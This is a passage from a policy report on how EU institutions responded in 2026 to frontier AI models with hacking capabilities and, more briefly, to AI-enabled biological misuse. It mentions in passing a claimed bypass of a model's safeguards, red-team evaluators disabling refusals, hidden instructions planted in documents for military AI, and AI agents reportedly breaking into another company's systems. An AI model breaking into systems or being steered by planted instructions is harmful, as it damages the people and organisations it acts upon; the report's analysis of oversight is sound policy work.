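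The likely victims bore the cost of all this. A bank that replaces an old payment system is safer whether the attacker uses Mythos, a Chinese model or no AI at all, which is a strong argument for the ECB's approach. But that approach does not reduce the number of dangerous models, and smaller companies outside finance have no supervisor pushing them to do the same.

### Thirty members of Parliament and a hearing without Anthropic

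In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen. According to Clubic, a French technology site, they warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules did not suit the new generation of tools and asked for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Parliament had spent the spring negotiating over the Omnibus, but this request was easier to agree on because it cost European companies nothing.

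Parliament's internal market committee, one of the two that had handled the AI Act, invited Anthropic to a public hearing. The company declined, saying the notice was too short. The refusal may have been purely practical, but it meant that members could not question the company in public about a model that finance ministers were treating as a possible threat to the banking system. At the time, Anthropic was briefing the Commission in private.

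### How ENISA got the model

The Commission and Anthropic then negotiated for more than three months. In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the agreement to early June, so the two sides probably agreed in principle first and left the details open. They disagreed about the type and scope of ENISA's access, which matter because evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards.

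On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. That month it also released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to approved partners only, and Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards, to the general public.

On 12 June Anthropic received an order from the American government, based on national security powers, to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. The government did not publish the order, so the public explanation comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.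 It also wrote that it had seen a demonstration that uncovered only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other publicly available models could also find.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The AI Act is closer to this than the American order was, although no EU body approves models before their release.

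More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the US government to lift the restriction. On 30 June, a limited group of approved US government bodies and Glasswing participants regained access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to Bloomberg, foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get Mythos, so the agreement with ENISA had not been put into practice.

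European advocates had hoped that ministries would act once they saw frontier models as a matter of national security. The United States took that view, and its first major use of it cut off Europeans' access to the models. A government with the developers on its territory can use the security argument to control who uses a model. The EU has only its market law and, since July, a Commission plan for structured access that depends on developers' cooperation.

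On 10 September, five months after Anthropic's first announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had launched Astra on 3 September with warnings about its cyber capabilities, and ENISA received it about a week later.

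The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act, which had started in August, may have contributed indirectly to the difference, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to be quick. Its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and it had not had to negotiate through an American ban on foreign users. Clubic called the testing of Mythos one of the first practical applications of Article 55. That is doubtful, because Article 55 puts duties on developers, and the power to inspect a model belongs to the Commission rather than ENISA. A Commission spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement", and the Commission did not say whether political pressure had mattered.

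The success was also partial, because ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model, did not get it either. On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to security teams that apply and meet its conditions, so the company still decides who qualifies.

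ENISA mostly coordinates and advises, while national agencies such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI handle much of the response to serious attacks. ENISA's access to Mythos will help defend a hospital in Lyon or a utility in Leipzig only if the agency can pass on its test findings quickly and on terms that Anthropic accepts.

### Access, protection or supervision

The institutions that reacted to Mythos all described it as a security problem, but they asked for different things.

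| Who | What they wanted | Type of request |
|---|---|---|
| Eurogroup ministers, May | Use of Mythos by European banks and companies | Access |
| Spain's economy minister, May | Early access for the whole EU, if necessary with the help of the AI Act | Access, with the law as leverage |
| Commissioner Dombrovskis, May | Resilience tests for European companies | Access |
| 30 members of Parliament, May | Access for ENISA and cybersecurity rules that suit the new models | Access and protection |
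| Parliament's internal market committee | Public answers from Anthropic | Scrutiny of the developer |
| ECB, July | Stronger defences at banks and their suppliers | Protection |
| Eurogroup president, June and July | European technology companies that can compete worldwide | Investment |

Almost no one in the table asked for stricter supervision of the model. The committee hearing came closest. Access for ENISA could lead to supervision if the agency shared its results with the AI Office, which can act on them. A bank's access would not lead to supervision, because the bank wants to repair its own software and has no reason to judge whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate.

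The finance ministers' demands included strikingly little of what others had asked for in the previous months. None of the ministers quoted from the Eurogroup meeting took up the call in Pour Demain's April letter for a stronger AI Office. Finance ministers could reply that supervision was somebody else's job. Mythos was also already tightly controlled, so their main complaint in May was that Europeans could not get access to a dangerous model, which stricter rules for its developer would not have solved.

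### The event, the advocates or dependence on American companies

The finance ministers took up AI-assisted hacking when they did because of Mythos. Advocates had warned about it throughout 2025, but the ministers acted within a month of Anthropic's announcement. They also heard about it at the meetings in Washington and from their bank supervisors. In that sense the most effective advocate was Anthropic, which said publicly that its own product was too dangerous to sell and named a large American bank among the first to benefit.

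But the danger alone does not explain why ministers asked for access. If it did, GPT-5.5 should have caused comparable alarm, since it did as well as the first Mythos on the 32-step test and OpenAI sold it openly. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos came first and got more publicity. Still, the most obvious difference for a European minister was that European companies could not get Mythos.

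Dependence on American companies explains the requests better. Concern about this dependence predated the American ban, which gave those already concerned an example. On 11 June, the day before the ban was ordered, the Eurogroup discussed "technological sovereignty", and Pierrakakis complained that Europe often failed to turn its innovations into global champions, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces inflation headwinds as ministers weigh energy-security strategies*. At the same meeting, Dombrovskis called for private capital to fund large European technology projects, as The Brussels Times' *Euro area leaders emphasise fiscal caution amid growing tech ambitions* reported.

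By the 9 July meeting the two concerns had merged. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, joined the ministers to talk about AI and financial stability, according to The Brussels Times' *Digital euro gains ground as AI debate divides eurozone finance ministers*. On his way in, Pierrakakis said that models like Mythos could reveal the weaknesses of almost every system in the world, including Europe's financial system, and called for more ambition in creating European champions, according to insider.gr's *Πιερρακάκης στο Eurogroup*. A European model as capable as Mythos would solve the problem of dependence, but it would not make the technology safer, because it would be just as useful to a criminal who got hold of it.

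The advocates probably had more influence in Parliament, where members asked for testing by a public body. They may also have helped officials work out what to ask for, though private lobbying leaves few traces. There is no sign that they changed the finance ministries' view of regulation.

The wish for access may even make supervision harder. Since August the Commission has had to enforce the AI Act against Anthropic, but it also needs the company's goodwill to get ENISA the next version of Mythos. A fine or a demand for changes could put that access at risk.

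## July and August 2026: the cybersecurity action plan and the start of enforcement

On 7 July 2026, the day the European Central Bank wrote to the banks, the Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. Less than four weeks later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for frontier models. The plan relies on those rules, which the security strategies of 2025 had ignored. But it puts no new duties on developers, and most of its new measures help Europeans use frontier models or repair software that attackers might target.

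### How the plan connects the AI Act to the security strategies

In the introduction, the European Commission listed the laws that already prepare the EU for AI-assisted attacks. It put the AI Act first, because the Act covers "risks of cyber misuse" from the most advanced models, and wrote that these laws contribute to the objectives of the Preparedness Union Strategy and ProtectEU. Advocates could now show an interior ministry an official text that treats supervising AI models as part of internal security.

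The connection is weak, though. In the plan, the Commission did not mention the preparedness strategy's risk assessment, crisis dashboard or coordination hub. It dealt almost entirely with cyber misuse, mentioned biology briefly and left out loss of control.

The Commission also concluded that the existing laws were good enough, writing that they would be "robust to technological and threat developments" if governments implemented them effectively. The 30 members of Parliament who had written to Virkkunen in the spring disagreed. According to tportal's *Europa opet nije za stolom i zaostaje*, a Croatian news report, they wanted an urgent update of the law, a European plan to reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking, and new rules on reporting and repairing software flaws. They got the plan, but only revised guidance on software flaws.

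### Nine actions, none of them binding

An action plan sets out what the Commission intends to do. It cannot create legal duties, but it can restate duties that companies and governments already have.

| Key action | Who is responsible | Due | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cyber risks | Commission | 2027 | No. Developers may choose it as their external evaluator |
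| 2. Blueprint for structured access | Commission with ENISA | End of 2026 | No. Guidance for developers |
| 3. Secure platform for testing AI as a cybersecurity tool | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 | No. Participants volunteer |
| 4. Guidance on AI-powered threats | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 | No |
| 5. Better handling of software flaws | Commission, governments, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 | Only through existing laws such as NIS2 |
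| 6. Pilot campaign to repair open-source software | ENISA | End of 2026 | No. Sponsors volunteer |
| 7. Grand Challenge on AI-assisted repair of flaws | Commission, with ENISA's cooperation | End of 2026 | No. A competition |
| 8. Computing power for cyber defence in the EU's AI Factories | Commission and governments | No date | No. The Commission "will aim to" provide it |
| 9. Training for cybersecurity staff | Commission, governments and industry | End of 2026 | No |

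Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations. This is accurate, although the Commission could reply that Article 55 already requires developers to assess and reduce the danger. The division of work is more revealing, since ENISA appears in six of the nine key actions and the AI Office in none. However, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which leads several of them.

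### Evaluating a model and testing a tool

The Commission used two footnotes to distinguish the evaluation capacity from the testing platform. Evaluators assess how much harm a model could do and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it. Testers on the platform assess whether a model is good at a defensive job, such as scanning a network for flaws or responding to a break-in.

In the earlier hospital example, specialists evaluating a new model would switch off its refusals and see whether it could break into a simulated hospital network, then switch the safeguards back on and try to get round them. The hospital's own security staff could use the testing platform to run the model in a simulated copy of their network and see whether it finds flaws they had missed or breaks anything. The European Commission wrote that the two tasks need different skills and resources.

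They also need different versions of the model. Participants on the platform will use their own access keys and pay their own costs, so they will presumably get whatever version the developer sells. Their results could show that a model is a useful assistant, but would reveal little about what it could do for a criminal who had bypassed its refusals.

The evaluation capacity would make it harder to use the Code of Practice's exception for developers who find no suitable outside tester. The Commission also promised to propose criteria for outside evaluators. If these are too strict, developers can go on saying that nobody qualifies, and if they are too loose, developers could use a consultant who is friendly to them.

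The new body's findings would reach the AI Office through the developer's Model Report, but the body would not certify that a model complies with the Act. The Commission also expected early warnings when the evaluators identified new risks.

It did not explain who would fund the body, which is supposed to help developers comply and to support the Commission in supervising them. These roles could conflict. If developers' fees funded the body, it would have the same reason to be lenient that the Centre for Future Generations had warned about. Public funding would avoid this problem.

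The platform is also due earlier, by the end of 2026, while the evaluation capacity is due in 2027. Europeans should therefore be able to try out frontier models as tools before they have their own evaluators to assess the models' dangers. A practical reason for this order is that the Joint Research Centre already runs a platform that it could upgrade. Virkkunen nevertheless called testing before release "key to reducing risk" in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

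ENISA will collect the results from the platform, but the plan contains no procedure for passing them to the AI Office. In February, Poland had asked for coordination between the two sides to be mandatory. The Commission only suggested that national cybersecurity authorities cooperate "as appropriate" with the AI Board, where governments discuss the AI Act.

### The blueprint for structured access

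The Commission accepted that safety could justify restricting access to models, but it objected that under structured access, foreign companies decided who got a model without explaining their criteria. In response, the Commission and ENISA will publish the blueprint, which will propose who in Europe should get access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and on what terms.

It will set separate criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, along with security conditions to prevent access from becoming a danger. It will also describe a mechanism for developers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and for organisations that already have a model to share what they learn. If this mechanism had existed in April, the Commission might have known about Project Glasswing before the public did, provided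 Anthropic had chosen to use it.

That condition matters because the blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers". Developers do have some reason to follow it, since they could present their compliance to the AI Office as a safeguard under the Code. But the Commission would then be judging a safeguard it had helped design, while hoping that the same company would give Europeans access.

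The blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a developer or "a third-country authority" withdraws a model. The Commission published the plan less than four weeks after the American order against foreign users. The plan suggests that governments might buy access jointly, which could get them better prices and perhaps earlier access. Joint buying would not protect them from another order, since an American company has to obey its own government regardless of its European contracts. The remaining protection is to have another model ready, and the Commission repeatedly encouraged organisations to use open-source models for defence.

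### ENISA's view: finding flaws is no longer the hard part

ENISA started drafting its own assessment on 4 May, the day the finance ministers first discussed Mythos. It shared the draft with the national teams that respond to cyber incidents and with EU-CyCLONe, the network of national authorities for large cyber crises, and revised it after their comments. In July it published the assessment as *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026) and promised to align its recommendations with the Commission's plan.

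The paper concentrates on what happens after someone finds a flaw. Maintainers have to confirm that it is real, write a fix and check that the fix does not introduce a new flaw. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the update. Frontier models speed up discovery far more than the later steps, so unfixed flaws pile up. One company told ENISA that it had recorded about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, then about 500 a day after it began using tools based on frontier models.

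Security updates can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. Many large organisations need a committee to approve each update, which may take longer than the attack. ENISA therefore expected that some operators might have to allow automatic updates, weighing the chance that one breaks something against the much greater chance of a break-in. A hospital might reasonably hesitate, since a failed update could shut down the systems it was meant to protect.

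Several of ENISA's figures on the speed of attacks come from security companies, which have a commercial interest in alarming figures. ENISA was also writing months before it got access to Mythos. The general trend in the figures is still plausible, and the British tests support it.

ENISA was more specific than the Commission about oversight. It recommended using the AI Act, alongside the cybersecurity laws, to make sure that developers assess and reduce systemic risks. It also suggested EU-wide benchmarks for evaluating advanced models, with standard simulated networks and attacks that chain several flaws together. The Commission promised better evaluation methods but not common benchmarks. Advocates had hoped that a security agency would support the supervision of models, as ENISA did here.

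ENISA also proposed using European authorities' data as leverage over AI developers. The authorities hold incident reports, malware samples and records of software flaws that would be valuable for training defensive AI. ENISA wrote that, with anonymisation and other safeguards, this data could help Europe in "procurement negotiations". Spain's economy minister had wanted to use the law for a similar purpose. Offering data may be the better approach, since it does not require the AI Office to combine supervising developers with negotiating purchases from them. But it would also give foreign companies information about European weaknesses.

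### Repairing open-source software

The Commission chose to start repairs with open-source software. It cited a finding by Black Duck, a software security company, that 98% of codebases contain open-source components. Volunteers maintain some of the most widely used components, and AI has made their work harder. ENISA described a flood of AI-generated reports of flaws, of uneven quality, that led one platform to pause new submissions to a programme that pays people for finding them. The companies ENISA spoke to said the quality of the reports has since improved, but this means there are now more real flaws to fix.

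In the pilot campaign, ENISA will match important open-source projects with sponsors, such as governments, manufacturers or operators of critical infrastructure. Sponsors can lend skilled people or provide AI tools. ENISA will also list AI services that help with repairs.

The Eclipse Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, had asked Europe in May to treat this work as "shared digital resilience infrastructure" and to invest in it. The campaign treats the work as shared but relies on voluntary sponsors to pay for it. A company that uses a free component benefits from its repair no matter who sponsors it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. The Commission intends to use the pilot's results when it sets up a separate instrument for maintaining open-source software. That instrument might solve the problem if it comes with funding.

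### Money for European AI and money for oversight

The plan includes funding to develop European technology. EU programmes will provide EUR 200 million for AI-based cybersecurity and the security of AI by the end of the current long-term budget. The European Innovation Council's investment fund will put EUR 100 million into defence start-ups by the end of 2026, including some that work on cyber and AI. The Commission estimated that building European frontier models would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. It proposed a new EU vehicle that would buy stakes in technology companies and attract private investment.

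The Commission specified no funding for the evaluation capacity and did not promise the extra AI Office staff that Pour Demain and its allies had requested in April. It wrote that the scientific panel, secure reporting channels and the Code of Practice would support enforcement.

Comparing the totals would be unfair, because testing a model costs far less than building one. A few tens of millions of euros a year would pay for a serious evaluation team, and that is a small fraction of the budget for a single frontier model. This makes the lack of a figure for evaluation harder to explain. An action plan is not a budget, and the call for proposals may eventually include a figure, but the Commission did give amounts for the projects it wanted to advertise.

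The Commission's case for European models also rests on security. It wrote that without them Europe would remain dependent on systems "that others can suddenly switch off", and that the cost of not building them "may be even larger" than the cost of building them. Virkkunen expressed more certainty, telling the public that it "will be even higher". Neither claim is backed by a calculation.

European frontier models would also create risks. The Commission has already chosen a consortium, EUROPA, to build an advanced open-source model in all 24 EU languages. If such a model became as good at hacking as Mythos, structured access would be useless because anyone could download the model. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed releasing models openly only to the extent that they have proved safe, with AI safety and security institutes leading on the thresholds. The action plan includes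 no such arrangement, although the AI Act's duties would apply to a European model that reached the systemic-risk class.

### The open letter and the other demands

The Commission wrote that it was launching the Grand Challenge in answer to "calls to address the threats posed by offensive AI". The footnote cites a public letter of support for a European Grand Challenge in AI and security. This is almost certainly the letter in *AIxCC Launches Call for Support for the EU AI & Cybersecurity Grand Challenge* (2026), which Security Delta, a Dutch network of security organisations, published on 12 May. Professors and researchers at Dutch universities started the letter, and Security Delta signed it, as did hundreds of researchers at European universities and people from industry.

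The idea predated Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. On 19 March, nearly three weeks earlier, the Dutch Cyber Security Council, which advises the government, wrote to the minister of justice and security and the state secretary for the digital economy. Security Delta's *Dutch Cyber Security Council Calls for Investment in AI and Cybersecurity Resilience* (2026) reports that the council asked them to support a European Grand Challenge, invest in Dutch companies and include AI-driven threats in government strategies. The ministers of defence, foreign affairs and economic affairs received copies. The letter was the kind of appeal to security ministries that advocates of oversight had in mind, but it asked for research and investment.

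The organisers' abbreviation, AIxCC, is also the name of an American competition. CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' networks, gave the results of that competition's August 2025 final in its post *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Seven teams' systems found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code within four hours, at an average cost of about USD 152 per task. The Commission cited the post in the plan.

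The Commission narrowed the idea, however. The letter's supporters wanted teams to study how AI could help attackers, now and in future, and to use that knowledge to build defences and expertise. The EU's competition will instead look for an AI system that helps security staff repair flaws. This fits ENISA's account of where the problem lies and avoids paying people to develop new attacks. But it leaves out the research that would have been most useful to the AI Office, which has to judge how dangerous a model is.

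On 19 May, Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, asked for greater cyber resilience, an AI cybersecurity strategy, faster implementation of NIS2 and an EU-compliant language model (*EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat*, 2026). The Commission took up all four demands in some form, but none of them concerned the supervision of developers.

Bart Groothuis, the Dutch liberal who had negotiated NIS2, also wanted to turn ENISA into a task force for AI cybersecurity and to certify AI security tools, so that companies would know which to trust (Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*). The plan gives ENISA much of that work but has no certification scheme. In the same debate, Markéta Gregorová of the Greens wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible".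 The Commission chose voluntary guidance instead. Gregorová leads Parliament's work on the new Cybersecurity Act, so she has a chance to put stronger access rules into law.

Supporters of oversight got part of what they wanted. The Commission adopted the argument for independent evaluators, which the Centre for Future Generations and the European Policy Centre had both made, and mentioned early notice of access programmes. It did not adopt Torchio and Goodgeri's request for interim reports before release. It is hard to tell how much any of these groups influenced the text, because similar ideas were circulating widely. For example, on 2 July the Paris Peace Forum (2026) published a white paper with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, that proposed aligning fragmented investment in research on AI-enabled cyber risk. The Commission also complained of fragmentation five days later, too soon to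 have copied the white paper.

### What the plan offered interior and defence ministries

Interior ministries had little reason to object to the plan. The Commission pointed out that the EU already funds police AI from research to deployment, and it included Europol among the bodies that would help with the testing platform. It did not ask the police to accept more oversight of their own systems, an issue that had caused much trouble in the Omnibus negotiations.

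In the plan's most urgent criticism, the Commission wrote that governments must put NIS2 into national law and implement it "as a matter of urgency", and must consider the risks from advanced AI when they supervise critical sectors. Virkkunen repeated the point about NIS2 at the launch, applying it to all member states. A ministry that wanted to act on frontier AI could start by finishing its overdue work on NIS2, which requires no position on the AI Act.

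ENISA quotes the Dutch national cybersecurity agency as calling frontier AI a structural shift in the pace of attack and defence, and the Irish one as urging organisations to review their equipment and install updates promptly. Belgium's agency thought the EU was especially exposed because it has so many small companies and interconnected suppliers. In these passages the agencies accepted the danger but favoured better defence over stricter supervision of developers.

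For defence ministries, the Commission promised a working group with ENISA, the member states and the European Defence Agency, which helps governments develop military capabilities. The group will address security risks from using frontier models in defence and in critical systems with both civilian and military uses. The Commission has set no date for it, and it is not among the nine key actions.

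The group will examine risks to armies that use the models. For example, a military planning system could leak secrets or follow instructions that an enemy had hidden in a document. The AI Now Institute had pointed out the vulnerability of such models when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the problem deserves attention, especially as the AI Act excludes purely military systems. But the group's task does not include the danger that public models pose to everyone else. The Commission neither named the AI Office as a member nor excluded it. The group appears in a passage about funding European capabilities "including for defence", which contains more about what a defence ministry could buy than about the risks.

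### What had appeared by late November

ENISA's July paper can count as an early part of Key Action 4, since it gives the kind of advice the Commission had asked for. It is less clear whether the other actions will arrive on time. The European Commission's web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November 2026, still describes the blueprint, the testing platform and the Grand Challenge as future work. This is weak evidence of delay, because officials don't always update such pages when a project starts, and the deadline was still five weeks away. But it suggests that the Commission was not yet advertising results five months after Mythos prompted an "urgent" plan.

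### Enforcement begins

The Commission's powers over developers started on 2 August, a date lawmakers had set long before Mythos. Before then, the AI Office could ask a developer for information or access but could not penalise a refusal.

The change mattered for the dispute over Mythos. In the spring, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had responded to the members of Parliament by noting that the EU could request access to models from August if necessary, tportal reported. That access is for supervision, whereas the blueprint covers access for defenders, which a developer may refuse for any reason.

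In late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies. The Code's drafters had expected 5 to 15 providers to carry the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Either that group had already grown, as the drafters had warned it would, or the Commission had also written to companies with only the basic duties for general-purpose models. If the group had grown that much, the small safety unit would have to divide its attention between a few developers whose models can run a cyberattack and many whose models are less capable.

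Requesting information is the mildest of the Commission's powers and a sensible place to start. A request does not accuse a company of wrongdoing, and the answers let officials compare companies before deciding which models to examine more closely. Requests also leave a record, and a false answer can lead to a fine, whereas a vague reply in a private compliance talk might have no consequences.

National ministries were not involved in these requests. An interior minister who wanted to know what the companies had told the AI Office would have to ask the Commission, and the action plan included no procedure for asking or answering.

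## 2025 and 2026: biological and chemical misuse in EU preparedness policy

CBRN risks have the same legal footing as cyber risks. The AI Act's preamble names both, and the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess both. By autumn 2026, concern about cyber risks had led to an action plan, a deadline for 110 banks and access to Mythos for ENISA. On chemical and biological threats, the Commission had mostly paid for stockpiles, detectors and exercises, which are useful no matter how an attacker got the weapon. It had also proposed one law that treats AI models as a biological danger, though its main purpose is to make European biotechnology more competitive.

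### Stockpiles, detection teams and a plan for health crises

The Preparedness Union Strategy treated CBRN threats largely as a supply problem. The Commission promised a stockpiling strategy and a medical countermeasures strategy for 2025, and published both that July. Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, medicines, tests and protective equipment needed in a health emergency. The Commission announced that the countermeasures strategy was meant to support health security and competitiveness and to protect against threats that include CBRN.

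The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, welcomed the EU's medical countermeasures and stockpiling strategies in January 2026 by 172 votes to none, with six abstentions (EESC, *EU Medical Countermeasures and Stockpiling Strategies*, 2026). It makes sense that the committee's section on industrial change prepared the opinion, because the policy brings orders to European manufacturers.

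In 2024 the Commission gave Italy, Poland and Romania almost EUR 70 million to staff and equip CBRN detection teams for rescEU, the EU's shared reserve of emergency teams. The detection teams identify and monitor contamination after an industrial accident or a security incident, and other member states can call on them from 2026 (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU funds rescEU detection and surveillance teams with €70 million*).

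On 28 November 2025, nine days after the Digital Omnibus, the Commission added a plan for health crises. EPR's *Prevention, Preparedness and Response of Health Crises* describes it as the first such plan at EU level, working alongside national plans, and reports that the Commission intended to test it in a simulation in 2026. The cover of the Commission's *Introducing the Union prevention, preparedness and response plan for health crises* (2025) has filing codes for public health, crisis response, home affairs, politico-military affairs and hybrid threats, so health and security officials had a document in common, as digital and interior officials did with ProtectEU. There is no code for telecoms, so the document did not reach the officials who handle the AI Act by that route.

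Most of these measures start to work once somebody is ill or a detector has found something. A vaccine protects people equally well whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a state laboratory. That is a good reason to buy vaccines, and it lets a health ministry prepare for an AI-assisted attack without taking a position on AI.

### The counter-terrorism unit

In ProtectEU, the Commission promised a CBRN action plan for 2026. A counter-terrorism unit in its home affairs department handles CBRN security. Wojtas (2026), an official in the department, presented the unit's work on 23 March at an event on biological threats. The presentation, *EU CBRN Security policy and activities*, lists the coming plan as the latest in a series that began in 2009.

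Wojtas's slides cover past poisonings and plots, training for police and fire services, and projects to protect stadiums, shopping centres and railway stations, but he did not mention AI. The unit had run exercises on the theft or transport of radioactive material in Romania, Poland and Spain. Researchers on the stadium project found that staff knew little about CBRN risks and that emergency procedures were often missing.

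The first of the policy's four objectives is to make CBRN materials harder to get. The others concern preparedness and response, cooperation with foreign partners, and the authorities' own knowledge of the risks. None aims to keep attackers from gaining expertise, which a model that taught dangerous skills would make easier, though one slide notes that chemical attacks take some knowledge. The omission proves little, because the presentation is not the action plan itself and a presenter who trains first responders has no particular reason to bring up language models.

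### The Biotech Act

The exception was the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a law proposed on 16 December 2025 to speed up clinical trials, attract investment and simplify the rules for biotechnology companies. The proposal also has a chapter on biodefence and misuse. In the recitals explaining that chapter, the Commission argues, as advocates of frontier oversight do, that general-purpose AI models "can lower the barrier for actors to misuse biotechnology", and that the AI Act's rules aim to reduce this danger.

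The chapter's main instrument is a check at the point of sale. A company that makes synthetic DNA to order, for example, would have to verify that customers for products on a short list of dangerous items have a legitimate and peaceful need, and it could not sell those products to the general public. It would also have to report suspicious orders to a national contact point and keep records for three years. Laboratory machines that make DNA on site would need built-in screening. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes these as harmonised rules, since current requirements differ between member states and some states have none.

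The chapter matters for AI even though most of it is about laboratory goods. Earlier safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, can be removed from a model with open weights. A seller's check doesn't depend on which model the customer used or where it came from. It is biology's closest equivalent to a software patch, though determined attackers may find sellers who ignore the rules.

The proposal also covers models directly, and distinguishes two dangers. General-purpose models may help more people cause harm. Specialised models, trained on large sets of biological sequences, may help experts to create something worse than nature or earlier programmes produced, and the AI Act does not cover all of them. The Commission wants an Advisory Group on Biosecurity, made up of independent scientists, to watch both kinds:

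1. If the group finds that a biological model outside the AI Act poses a systemic risk, it sends the Commission a "qualified alert".
2. If it suspects a model that the AI Act does cover, it informs the AI Act's scientific panel.
3. The panel can then send its own alert to the AI Office, which has legal powers over the developer.

The AI Office would help to set the group up. The procedure is the most concrete link between a preparedness measure and the supervision of frontier models in any of these texts. It goes further than the July 2026 cybersecurity plan, which has no set procedure for passing ENISA's results to the AI Office. However, the recitals describe the procedure as a one-way channel from biologists to AI supervisors, so they don't oblige the AI Office to tell the group what it reads in a developer's Model Report. For models outside the AI Act, the recitals call for "necessary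 risk mitigation measures" without naming who would take them.

The Commission defended the checks largely on economic grounds. It argued that differing national rules raise costs, especially for companies that already take security seriously, and said industry had asked for a common framework. The main legal basis is again the internal market. The Omnibus had already expanded the AI Office's powers on competitiveness grounds, and this proposal, which industry wanted for other reasons, includes a biosecurity rule on the same grounds.

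In the EU Biotech Act, biosecurity competes for attention with clinical trials and venture capital. The Centre for Future Generations' submission on the Act put biosecurity last of four themes, after manufacturing rules, infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes, although it used medical countermeasures as its example throughout. The Commission skipped the usual full impact assessment, citing "political urgency", and left defence uses of biotechnology to a second proposal expected in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Biotech Act Unveiled* (2025).

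The Council's filing codes for the proposal cover research, biotechnology, the environment, food and farming, but not home affairs, civil protection or telecoms. These codes are only a rough guide, since they also omit public health even though the law is about medicines. Judging by the codes on its cover, though, the one text that connects biological misuse with the AI Act did not go to the ministries that advocates most wanted to reach.

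| Measure | Main purpose | AI models as a biological or chemical danger | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling and medical countermeasures, as announced in the preparedness strategy | Supplies for emergencies of every kind | No | Not mentioned |
| CBRN security policy, as Wojtas presented it in March 2026 | Detection, training and exercises | No | Not mentioned |
| Proposed Biotech Act | Competitive biotechnology, with checks on dangerous products | Yes, in the recitals | Yes, with a route to the AI Office |
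| Cybersecurity and AI action plan, July 2026 | Defence against AI-assisted hacking | In a footnote and half a sentence | Yes, mainly for cyber risks |

The last row shows the difference between the two halves most clearly. The European Commission wrote in the footnote that models' biological capabilities were "continuously increasing" and could endanger public health and public security if misused. None of the nine key actions is based on that warning. The evaluation capacity planned for 2027 "must include cybersecurity", but biology is optional.

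### The laboratory trial

Whether this imbalance is a mistake depends partly on how much the models help. The best public test so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They gave 153 people without laboratory experience a series of practical tasks that stand in for skills a would-be weapon maker might need. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

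This null result deserves weight because the participants did physical laboratory work. Models had been scoring well on written biology tests for some time, but the trial suggests that such scores overstate what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

The trial does not show that the models were useless. With about 76 people in each group, the percentages come to four people against five, a difference of one person. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The participants were also novices. A trained biologist stuck on one difficult step might gain more or less from the same model, and we can't tell which from this trial.

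The trial's age is the larger problem. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after they published. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute could report on a new model within days, because the model does the whole task itself. But a laboratory trial needs dozens of volunteers, supervised benches and weeks or months of work. By the time the results are out, developers have usually released better models, so a government that waits for a trial will usually have evidence only about older ones.

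### What developers declared about their own models

Developers' own assessments are more current but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic had already put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training obtain such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent two months later, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

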